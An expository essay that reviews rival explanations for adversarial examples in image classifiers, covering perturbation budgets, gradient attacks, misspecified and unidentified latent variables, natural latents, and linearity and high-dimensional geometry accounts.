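# Why adversarial examples exist: misspecified latent variables and the rival explanations

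## Adversarial examples and the explanations on offer

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a trained model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled correctly, and changed each one by less than two of the 255 brightness steps per pixel on average. AlexNet then labelled every picture in their display an ostrich. They had picked the pictures at random and had to magnify the changes tenfold to make them visible.

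In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) reviewed the rival explanations for adversarial examples and found no consensus. The cause matters for more than security, because if a network scores 95% on photographs without using anything like what people mean by "cat", a high test score is weak evidence that it learned what its designers wanted.

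### Budgets, attacks and robust accuracy

The definition needs a limit on the change, since enough change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget, ε. They measure the change with a norm, which reduces all the pixel changes to one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

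Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, meaning that the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by the full 8 steps would cover an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) set an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the same photographs, less than a third of that distance, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. Both norms are stand-ins for the property people care about, that the change leaves the right answer the same, because nobody has a formula for that property.

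Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the images are unaltered. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the images that no perturbation within the budget could make the model misclassify, but nobody can test every perturbation. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, and a better attack can only lower it.

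Most attacks run the machinery of training in reverse. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. An attack holds the weights still and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each colour value, whether a nudge up or a nudge down does the damage. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

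x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. Every value moves by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the allowed perturbation after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. Adversarial training runs this kind of attack while the network is learning and trains it on the perturbed images.

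### What an explanation has to explain

Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for at least four facts: they occur almost everywhere, they transfer between models, the perturbations look like noise, and adversarially trained models lose some accuracy on clean inputs.

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network they studied, and they could also fool linear classifiers. Seven years later, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that virtually any correctly classified input has an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network that classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a PGD attack at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.7%.

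Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero. Directions in which a small change causes an error must therefore be rare, yet almost every image has one.

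An adversarial perturbation transfers when it is built to fool one model and also fools another. The same 2013 work ran the cleanest early test of this, splitting 60,000 digits into two halves and training a network on each. Perturbations built against the first network, scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, gave the second network an error rate of 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size. At their original size of about 0.06, the error rate was only 5.9%, against 2.4% for noise. Transfer was therefore real but limited at the smaller size, and it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are accidents of one training run.

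The perturbations also look like static. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s, a model simple enough that the worst possible perturbation follows directly from its weights. At ε = 0.25, this perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet a person looking at the pattern would not guess that it had anything to do with 3s and 7s. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes the fragile patterns in photographs as noise-like and meaningless to people. However, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) argues that some of these patterns are entangled with features that people would recognise. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that after adversarial training, the gradients with respect to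 the image line up much better with what people see. An explanation of adversarial examples therefore has to account for why ordinary training produces static and adversarial training does not.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on clean images. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Crawford and colleagues, it raised robust accuracy from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%. Ilyas and colleagues saw the same pattern under their ℓ2 budget, where clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 90.8%. Surprisingly, the effect on clean accuracy gets worse with more training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most visibly on handwritten digits. As they added images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss.

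### Latent variables and intended concepts

A latent variable is a quantity that we don't observe directly but that explains or predicts what we do observe. For example, a clerk in a windowless office might notice that dripping coats, wet umbrellas and muddy shoes tend to appear together when colleagues arrive. Rain is the latent variable that explains why, though the clerk never sees it.

Suppose a company trains a program to detect rain from photographs of the lobby. The program may learn to check whether the doormat is dark and wet. On ordinary days the doormat predicts rain about as well as anything else in the picture, so the program passes any test that uses only photographs from ordinary days. But someone can fool it whenever they like by pouring water on the doormat. The designers meant the program to track rain, the intended concept, but it tracks another variable that usually correlates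 with rain.

"Cat" is a latent variable in the same sense, because we observe the pixels and the cat explains them. Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples as a sign that even classifiers with excellent test scores are not learning "the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". But this does not show that the network's variable is a mistake. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the case of a pattern that people cannot recognise but that correctly predicts the labels of new, natural images. People might well use such a pattern too if they could see it.

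### Seven accounts

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the nearly linear way networks respond to their inputs, which results partly from designers choosing components that are easy to train. In an image with thousands of pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output when they all push it in the same direction.

Geometric accounts attribute adversarial examples to the high dimension of the data. For certain kinds of high-dimensional data, any decision boundary (the surface where a classifier changes its answer) must pass close to a large share of the inputs.

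The limited-data account holds that networks are fragile because training sets large enough for accuracy are too small for robustness. It starts from a result in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In a simple model with two clouds of points, one example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy needs many more.

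Another explanation is that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the network, is biased toward fragile solutions. The same architecture can fit the same data equally well with a robust solution, but ordinary training finds a fragile one.

Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features in the data. These patterns help predict the label, even on new images, but a small perturbation can reverse their link to it. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these features, and an attacker can alter them to cause errors.

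In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. A small push along many overlapping directions could then activate a feature that should be inactive.

The last explanation is that the model's latent variables are misspecified. When no setting of a model's parameters matches how the data arise, the internal variables that predict best may not be the ones people have in mind. A perturbation can then change the variable the model uses for "cat" without changing whether the image shows a cat.

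The table gives each account in its plainest form. Most of them have subtler versions that would soften the predictions.

| Account | Where it places the cause | A prediction that separates it from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Model family | Less linear networks resist attack better. If non-robust features are the cause, they do not, because the same fragile patterns remain in the data. |
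| High-dimensional geometry | Data (their dimension and spread) | No classifier can be robust on the affected data. If gradient descent's bias is the cause, robust classifiers exist and training misses them. |
| Limited data | Data (their quantity) | Fragility fades as the training set grows. If non-robust features are the cause, it persists even with unlimited data. |
| Gradient descent's bias | Training method | A different training rule finds a robust network with no loss of accuracy, from the same architecture and data. On the geometric account there is none to find. |
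| Non-robust features | Data (their content) | A network that learns only from the patterns in perturbations still classifies ordinary images well. If perturbations exploit one network's blind spots, it does not. |
| Superposition | Representation | With the same data, a layer with more room per feature resists attack better. If non-robust features are the whole cause, extra room changes nothing. |
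| Misspecified latent variables | Choice of concept | A model whose variables follow the way each class arises resists attacks it never trained on. On the geometric account it fares no better than any other model. |

Several of these accounts can be true together because they work at different levels. Photographs might contain fragile but predictive patterns, gradient descent might favour them, and the network might store them in an overcrowded layer. The network's concept of "cat" would then differ from the human one. Ilyas and colleagues present the limited-data result as a natural consequence of their own view, because robust training discards some of the useful information in each image and so needs more images. They also say that non-robust features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples.

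*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives direct evidence that adversarial examples have a mixture of causes. Li, Fan and colleagues ran controlled tests of several candidates and concluded that geometric factors tend to produce the errors more directly, while statistical factors make them worse. For instance, when they removed the rule that a classifier's output probabilities must sum to one, the network became less confident in its wrong answers.

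Crawford and colleagues found two kinds of adversarial example in a single network. They trained four more copies from different random starting points and checked whether perturbations that fooled the original also moved the copies' average answer. At a perturbation budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful perturbations barely moved it, which suggests that they exploited quirks of the original network. At 8/255 the figure was 0.2%, and nearly all the perturbations carried patterns that the copies had also learned. The budget therefore affects which explanation looks right.

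*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, with probability at least 0.95, one gradient step flips the yes-or-no answer of an image network with random weights. For typical inputs, the step's length is on the order of the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen much, and smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU. Under these assumptions, the fragility cannot come from the data or the training method, because the network is untrained. The proof gives no reason to expect a perturbation built for one random network to work on another, so transfer needs another explanation.

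## The argument from misspecified latent variables

Jacob Steinhardt's blog post *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the clearest argument for blaming a network's latent variables, though it does not mention adversarial examples. Steinhardt asks what can go wrong when people want something from a model other than the predictions they trained it to make. An economist may fit a model to people's past purchases but want to know how those people would react to a new policy. An engineer may want a self-driving car to learn what an expert driver values, but can only record what the driver does. In both cases they want to learn a latent variable, and a model can predict the recorded data accurately but still get that variable wrong.

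### Good predictions from the wrong variables

The argument rests on the standard statistical definition of misspecification. A model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters θ. It is well-specified if some setting θ* matches the true distribution, and misspecified otherwise. If the model is well-specified, choosing the parameters that predict best will recover θ* as the data grow, given some technical conditions. A misspecified model has no θ* to recover, and the parameters that predict best may be best only for the data at hand. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), an entry in a statistician's online notebook, remarks that very few models deserve to count as well-specified.

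Steinhardt illustrates this with a graph of a straight line fitted to a curve. For example, suppose the true relationship is y = x² and we fit a line by least squares to points spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The intercept is the average of y minus the slope times the average of x, or 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The line fits well between 0 and 1, accounting for about 94% of the variation in y and never being off by more than 1/6.

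If we collect the points between 2 and 3 instead, the best line has slope 5 and intercept −37/6. At x = 2.5, where the true value is 6.25, this line predicts 6.33 and the line fitted between 0 and 1 predicts 2.33.

More data between 0 and 1 would not have helped, because it would only have fixed the slope more firmly at 1. This is how misspecification differs from overfitting, where a model has too few data points and fits their noise. Anyone who took the slope as a fact about the world, such as how fast y rises with x, would get 1 or 5 depending on which values of x they looked at.

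Steinhardt then adds an unobserved variable z between the input x and the output y. Economists call this a structural equation model:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | z)

In Steinhardt's example, y is the drink that a shopper buys, z is the shopper's utility (how much they want each drink), and x is the recorded information about the shopper and the drinks. Unlike the slope of the line, z can have a true value even when the model is misspecified, because the shopper really does want some drinks more than others. Steinhardt calls it a "notational sleight of hand" to fit the model to sales, work out z, and report it as what shoppers want, because naming a variable "utility" does not make it the shopper's utility.

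Suppose that shoppers prefer cold drinks on warm days but nobody recorded the temperature. The fitted model can compensate for the missing variable in several ways. If a recorded variable tracked the temperature, such as the hour of the sale, the model may treat it as a cause of wanting cold drinks. The model may also become less certain about utility, or move the utilities closer together and so attribute more of the purchases to chance. Steinhardt expects a mixture of all three, which would systematically bias what the model implies about people's wants. The sales forecasts can still be accurate as long as the hour and the temperature keep their old relationship. He admits that the drinks example is silly and points to timber auctions, where a designer who wants to change the rules must know what the bidders really value.

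Steinhardt proposes testing predictions across many distributions. A value for a latent variable is good if it predicts well in a wide range of counterfactual situations, ones that could have arisen but did not. A model that relies on the hour would fail in a situation where the shop opened only at night. A good value of z therefore has to match reality in every feature that would affect an observation in at least one of these situations. Steinhardt concedes that he does not know how to train a model this way, since nobody observes the counterfactuals.

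A reader at Johns Hopkins University, commenting on the post, objected that counterfactuals do not avoid misspecification, because a model of counterfactuals can be misspecified too. The objection seems right about training, but the proposal still works as a test. The line fitted between 0 and 1 fails it when checked at x = 2.5. The same reader pointed out that the eye colours of siblings correlate reliably although neither causes the other. So a variable could pass many of these tests and still not be the one the designers meant.

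### From drinks to images

Readers of the post brought up adversarial examples. One cited a toy case in which a well-specified model with too little data classifies well but fails under adversarial perturbation, and attributed the failure to the lack of data rather than to misspecification. Another asked whether the perturbation is itself a kind of misspecification.

In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) link latent variables to adversarial examples more formally. They assume that two independent latent variables produce each image: content, which determines the label, and style, which covers everything else. An attack adds a perturbation that depends on the image, its label and the network's weights. The perturbation is zero for ordinary images and is chosen to raise the loss for adversarial ones, so an attack is an intervention on the process that produces the data. Once we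 know the image, style and content are no longer independent. If a photograph of a cat is dark, for example, learning that the room was dim makes it less likely that the cat was black. Zhang and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable because they rely too much on this association between style and label, which an attacker can change.

This conclusion is stronger than their assumptions allow. If style is independent of content, a network that used only style would predict the label no better than chance. Style helps only in interpreting the rest of the image, and even an ideal classifier would use it for that. Zhang and colleagues' defence works well in their experiments, but they note that it closely resembles existing forms of adversarial training. We therefore cannot tell from its success whether the causal explanation is correct.

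*CausalAdv* is about spurious correlation, not misspecification in Steinhardt's sense. Neither work applies the structural equation model to a classifier, but doing so is straightforward. Let x be the pixels, y the label and z the network's internal variable for "cat". People supply the labels, and they recognise cats using what they know about animals, bodies and space. If no setting of the network's weights computes the variable that people use, the network will learn whichever variable it can compute that best predicts their labels in photographs, and an attacker can exploit the difference between the two variables.

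Misspecification explains why a model goes wrong far from its training data, but adversarial examples lie very close to ordinary photographs, so something else has to explain them. The line through the parabola fails badly at x = 2.5, far outside the range from 0 to 1. At x = 1.1, just outside the range, it makes only a small error, predicting 0.93 when the true value is 1.21.

### Three different claims

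When people say that a network has learned the wrong concept, they may mean any of three things:

- The model is misspecified, so no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution.
- The latent variable is unidentified, so several versions of it fit the data equally well but disagree on other inputs.
- The latent variable is predictive but non-human, so it works on real data but is not a concept that people use.

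The parabola is a case of misspecification without the identification problem, because the data between 0 and 1 determine a single best line.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose a model predicts y as a weighted sum of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and x₁ = x₂ = y in every training example. The weights (1, 0) fit perfectly, and so do (−9, 10), since −9y + 10y = y. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well. The model is well-specified and there is no noise, but more examples of the same kind would never rule out any of these solutions.

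If an input with y = 1 has x₂ lowered by 0.2, the weights (1, 0) still give 1, but the weights (−9, 10) give −9 + 8 = −1. If the sign of the output decides the class, the second model changes its answer. The intended concept is still positive on any reasonable reading, since x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0.8 and their average is 0.9. An attacker who can move both inputs can change the answer by raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by just over 1/19 each, or about 0.053. This closes the gap left by the parabola example. The model responds steeply to the difference between x₁ and x₂, which was always zero in training, so a small step in that direction has a large effect.

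The same reader who blamed the data also suggested that plentiful data can fail to identify a latent variable only if the model is misspecified. The two-input case is a counterexample, but it shows only that a fragile solution can fit the data, not that training would produce it. Gradient descent starting from zero weights would reach (½, ½), which is as robust as any solution here. Anyone who attributes adversarial examples to unidentified variables therefore also has to explain why real training ends up somewhere closer to (−9, 10).

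Real networks allow a lot of this kind of ambiguity. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have almost the same output probabilities but dissimilar internal representations, even when both are arbitrarily close to the best possible fit. It also reports signs that larger models tend to have more similar representations, so there may be less ambiguity in practice than in principle.

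Another of Steinhardt's readers objected that a capable learner would not keep fitting a line to a parabola, but would try other kinds of curve until one fitted. This is a serious objection for neural networks, because large enough ones can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. However, a richer family of models can replace misspecification with an identification problem. A family that contains every continuous function contains both y = x² and a function that equals x² up to 1 and then falls to zero. Data from between 0 and 1 fit both equally well. For large image classifiers, unidentified variables therefore seem a more plausible problem than misspecification in the strict sense.

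The claim about non-human variables can be true even if neither of the others is. Suppose every cat's fur has a faint ripple that cameras record but people cannot see, and no other animal has it. A well-specified model with unlimited photographs could correctly learn to use the ripple to recognise cats. Someone could then erase the ripple from a photograph with an invisible change, and the model would no longer recognise the cat. The model would have made no statistical error, and its variable's only flaw would be that people do not share it.

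*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) similarly argues that adversarial examples arise partly because models have not learned the robust concepts that people use to tell objects apart. *Discussion and Author Responses*, in which Ilyas and colleagues answer their critics, usefully distinguishes a model's sensitivity to a feature from its reliance on that feature. The model with weights (−9, 10) is sensitive to the difference between its inputs but gets no predictive value from it, whereas the model that uses the ripple relies on the ripple to make predictions.

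Evidence that a network's concept differs from ours does not always show why it differs. Salvatore and colleagues found that networks confidently classify an enormous range of inputs as "cat", including images that look like pure noise to people. The networks might be using a non-human variable that predicts well. But an unidentified variable would produce the same finding, because ordinary photographs do not constrain what a network does with noise.

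### When the data cover every input

A result in Petersen and Zech's textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025) makes the role of identification more precise. For a problem with two classes, they assume a ground truth, which is how a person would classify each possible input. The ground truth can also mark an input as nonrelevant. For example, if the classes are pandas and wombats, a picture of noise is nonrelevant. The data exhaust the domain if every relevant input can occur in the data.

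A Bayes-optimal classifier gives the more likely label for every input that can occur. If the data exhaust the domain, this classifier has no adversarial examples, because every input is either nonrelevant, and so does not count, or one that the classifier labels in agreement with the ground truth. Otherwise, adversarial examples can exist, because Bayes-optimality does not restrict the classifier's labels on inputs that never occur.

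The domain includes more than photographs. Petersen and Zech point out that a photograph of a panda with a little noise added is no longer a photograph, so it lies outside the data, yet a person still sees a panda. For a CIFAR-10 image, the usual noise limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each colour value, so a single photograph has up to 17^3072 versions, or about 10^3780. Adversarial training adds some of the most damaging ones to the data.

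Their example of a Bayes-optimal classifier with adversarial examples has the same structure as the weights (−9, 10). All the data lie on a line through the origin, in a direction w̄, and the sign of w̄ · x gives the true class. The classifier has weights αw̄ + (1 − α)v, where v is a direction at right angles to the line and α is between 0 and 1. On the data, v · x is always zero, so the classifier is always right. But when α is small, its decision boundary runs close to the data. With α = 0.1, a data point 1 unit from the true boundary is only about 0.11 from the classifier's boundary.

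Covering the domain guarantees the absence of adversarial examples only for a Bayes-optimal classifier. In another of their examples, the data can fall anywhere and a linear classifier's boundary is slightly tilted from the true one. However small the perturbation budget, there is some chance of drawing an input that has an adversarial example within that budget. An imperfect classifier can still have no adversarial examples if every input it gets wrong is further than the budget from every input it gets right.

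The result also assumes that people's answers match the more likely label wherever data can occur. This assumption does not cover altered images that fall outside the data. In the example of the cat's ripple, people would still see a cat if the ripple were erased. If images without the ripple never occur naturally, the data do not cover the whole domain, and a Bayes-optimal classifier can still get those images wrong.

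### When two models must share a concept

Two models can make the same predictions with different latent variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical account of when one model's variables must be translatable into the other's. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each model the same environment. Both models assign the same probabilities to two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he chose.

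They require each agent's latent variable to explain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. This condition is called mediation, and for Alice it is:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, one roll of a loaded die helps us predict another only because it is evidence about the die's bias. Once we know the bias, the rolls are independent.

Redundancy is the other condition. It requires that each observable is enough on its own to determine the latent variable:

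Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph, because any one patch reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it is redundant in this way and also accounts for what the parts tell us about each other. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it from any sizeable region, and once we know it, distant regions tell us nothing more about each other.

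They prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable is a natural latent. Bob's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, so whatever they share must pass through it. Alice's variable can be worked out from either observable, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's variable must determine it. For the converse, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent variable, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone. He may also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ alone as well, which is the redundancy condition.

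The guarantee is only that Bob's variable determines Alice's, since Bob's may contain more information. If both are natural latents, each determines the other. The theorems also tolerate some error. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the other's result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

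Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone with the same result, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given that quantity. "Cat" does not obviously meet these conditions in a photograph. If X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of the picture, knowing that it shows a cat does not make them independent, because they still share the fur colour and the lighting. The cat may also be entirely in one half, in which case "cat" cannot be computed from the other half alone.

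Even a perfect natural latent would not rule out adversarial examples, as the two-input case shows. There x₁ = x₂ = y, so y can be read from either input, and once y is known the inputs have no further information in common. This makes y an exact natural latent. The models with weights (1, 0) and (−9, 10) both compute y correctly on every input that occurs, so their variables translate perfectly into each other, but the second model still fails when x₂ drops by 0.2. The theorem covers only the distribution that the two agents agree on, and a perturbed input can lie outside it. A model could use redundancy to read the variable from many places and average the results, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained network will do so.

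Wentworth and Lorell argue that shared concepts are common in practice. Children learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already narrowed down the possible meanings, and researchers have had some success grafting parts of one neural network onto another. But *The Plan* (2025), their account of their research programme, acknowledges that natural latents leave open how a trained network represents the structure of its environment. A reader replied that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human mind, and so may not be natural for an AI. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises the literature for having too few detailed examples. Another difficulty, raised in *The Pointers Problem*, is that people's own latent variables may be misspecified.

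### What would count against the account

The latent-variable account risks becoming circular. If the only evidence that a network has the wrong concept is that someone can fool it, then "wrong concept" just means "easy to fool". To test the account, researchers need a measure of the network's concept that does not involve attacks.

Steinhardt's counterfactual test could provide a way to check the latent-variable account. Researchers could take a set of networks with similar clean accuracy and test them on drawings, unusual backgrounds, bad weather and other changes not designed to fool them. If the account is right, the networks that cope best with these changes should also tend to be the most robust to attack. If there were no such relationship across many networks, the account would lose much of its appeal.

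A more direct test would vary the specification itself. *Latent variables in generative models* (2020), a research blog entry, describes an attempt to compare generative models, which describe how the data arise, with discriminative ones, which only predict the label. The discriminative models did worse under attack, but the entry acknowledges that the comparison was unfair because the generative models exactly matched the process that had produced the data. It proposes a fairer test using generative models that are wrong in realistic ways. If these were just as robust as the exact models, correct specification could not explain the robustness. If even the exact models were as fragile as ordinary classifiers, that would be even stronger evidence against the misspecification account.

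Adding the missing variation to the training data would test the claim about unidentified variables. In the two-input case, examples where x₁ and x₂ differ would rule out the weights (−9, 10). Similarly, training a network on correctly labelled examples that vary in a previously constant direction should make it more robust in that direction. If it doesn't, the missing variation was not the cause of the network's vulnerability there.

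Transfer is also a problem for this claim. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* treats it as evidence against quirks of gradient descent as the cause, but it counts equally against variables that the data leave undetermined, unless something in the training steers different networks to the same choice. A non-human variable that predicts the label would explain transfer more easily, because learning it would improve any network's predictions. That version of the account fails if the patterns in adversarial perturbations do not predict the labels of ordinary images. Researchers have tested this by relabelling and filtering training data.

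Daniely and Mehalel's result limits all three claims, because it shows that random networks have adversarial examples even though they have not learned any concept, right or wrong. The latent variables matter only if training on better ones removes a fragility that was already present before training.

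## Proofs and tests of linearity and high-dimensional geometry

Networks with random weights are already vulnerable to adversarial examples, so part of the cause may be unrelated to which concepts a network learns. Linearity and high dimension are the simplest candidates, and the mathematics behind both is easy to check.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, w · x. Adding a perturbation η shifts the output by w · η. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does the most damage by moving every input by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative (or the reverse, to lower the output). This perturbation is η = ε · sign(w), and it shifts the output by

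w · η = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the shift grows in proportion to n even though no single input moves by more than ε.

For a CIFAR-10 photograph and the usual budget of 8/255, if every weight has size m, the aligned perturbation shifts the output by 3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 96m. If we choose the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 1.7m. Both perturbations change each colour value by the same amount, but the aligned one has 55 times the effect. This would explain why random noise does so little harm and why training on it is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of size ε, it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9%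 for a network trained on adversarial perturbations.

Deep networks may be close enough to linear for this arithmetic to apply. Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence is that a single step along the gradient so often fools a network. A step of 0.1 made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of preprocessed CIFAR-10 photographs, with an average confidence of about 97% in its wrong answers.

### Why linearity is not enough

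A shift of 96m matters only if it is large compared with the model's ordinary output. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the ordinary output, w · x, can also grow in proportion to n. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied n by 51. They then trained a linear classifier at each size to tell 3s from 7s. Fooling 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size. Both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions made no visible difference.

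They also constructed a problem with 10,000 pixels and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random static, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the static and average the right half. An attacker can only change its answer by shifting the right half past mid-grey, which would also change a person's answer.

The difference depends on how the weights line up with the images. If the weights resemble a blurry 3 minus a blurry 7, each extra pixel adds to both the ordinary output and the attacker's shift. If they flip sign between neighbouring pixels, a smooth image's contributions nearly cancel, while the attacker's still add up.

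Tanay and Griffin call their own explanation boundary tilting. Suppose two classes differ along one direction and the images hardly vary along another. Tilting the decision boundary towards the second direction changes few of the classifier's answers but brings the boundary much closer to the images. In one of their examples, the variance along the second direction is a millionth of the variance along the first. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers, but the distance from the centre of a class to the boundary shrinks with the cosine of the angle, to about a sixth of what it was. The weights (−9, 10) from the two-input case are an extreme version, tilted 87 degrees away from (½, ½).

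Overfitting can cause this tilt. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to distinguish 3s from 7s, gradually weakening the regularization that limits overfitting. As they did, the angle between the learned boundary and the boundary midway between the average 3 and the average 7 rose from about 4 to 83 degrees, and the perturbations came to look like static. They suspect that something similar happens in deep networks.

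But tilting does not require overfitting. When the digits were rescaled so that every direction had the same variance, the classifier still got 98.5% of test digits right, yet perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answers. Rounding errors had left a tiny amount of variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling amplified it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like pictures.

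There is also direct evidence that networks are not very linear at the scale of an attack. For a linear model, one step along the gradient's sign is the worst perturbation available, so further steps gain nothing. But *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) recounts that attacks taking several steps soon defeated networks trained to withstand single-step attacks.

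Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the departure from linearity. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and their algorithm finds every linear piece along a line between two inputs. They applied it to the line from each test image to its adversarial version, and to another line in a random direction. The lines crossed many pieces, whereas an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same piece if the linear account held exactly. In one comparison, the adversarial direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as the random direction, although the ratio was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the images.

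Crossing many pieces matters because their slopes differ. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250% on average. Robustly trained networks had as few as one-fifth as many pieces, so the more robust networks were more linear, which is the opposite of what the linear account predicts.

Li and colleagues tried to weaken linearity with a penalty that keeps weights small. Under attack, networks with different penalties differed clearly in confidence but not consistently in accuracy. The test is weak because smaller weights make a network's slopes gentler without making it less linear.

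None of this refutes the arithmetic. Single-step attacks work, so the slope at the original image must still be a useful guide some distance away. But we cannot predict from linearity alone which classifiers will be fragile, because the classifier of black and white half-images is linear but not fragile.

### Spheres in high dimensions

Geometric accounts make no assumption about the form of the model. They rely on concentration of measure. The northern half of a globe, plus a belt reaching a tenth of a radius south of the equator, covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the same region leaves out less than one point in seven million. This is because the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with 3,072 coordinates a typical one is only about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Nearly every point is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction we choose as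 north.

The isoperimetric inequality extends this to regions of any shape. A half-sphere gains the least area of any region covering half the sphere when we extend its edge by a fixed distance. So if a classifier assigns at least half the sphere to other classes, nearly every point is close to a point that the classifier labels differently.

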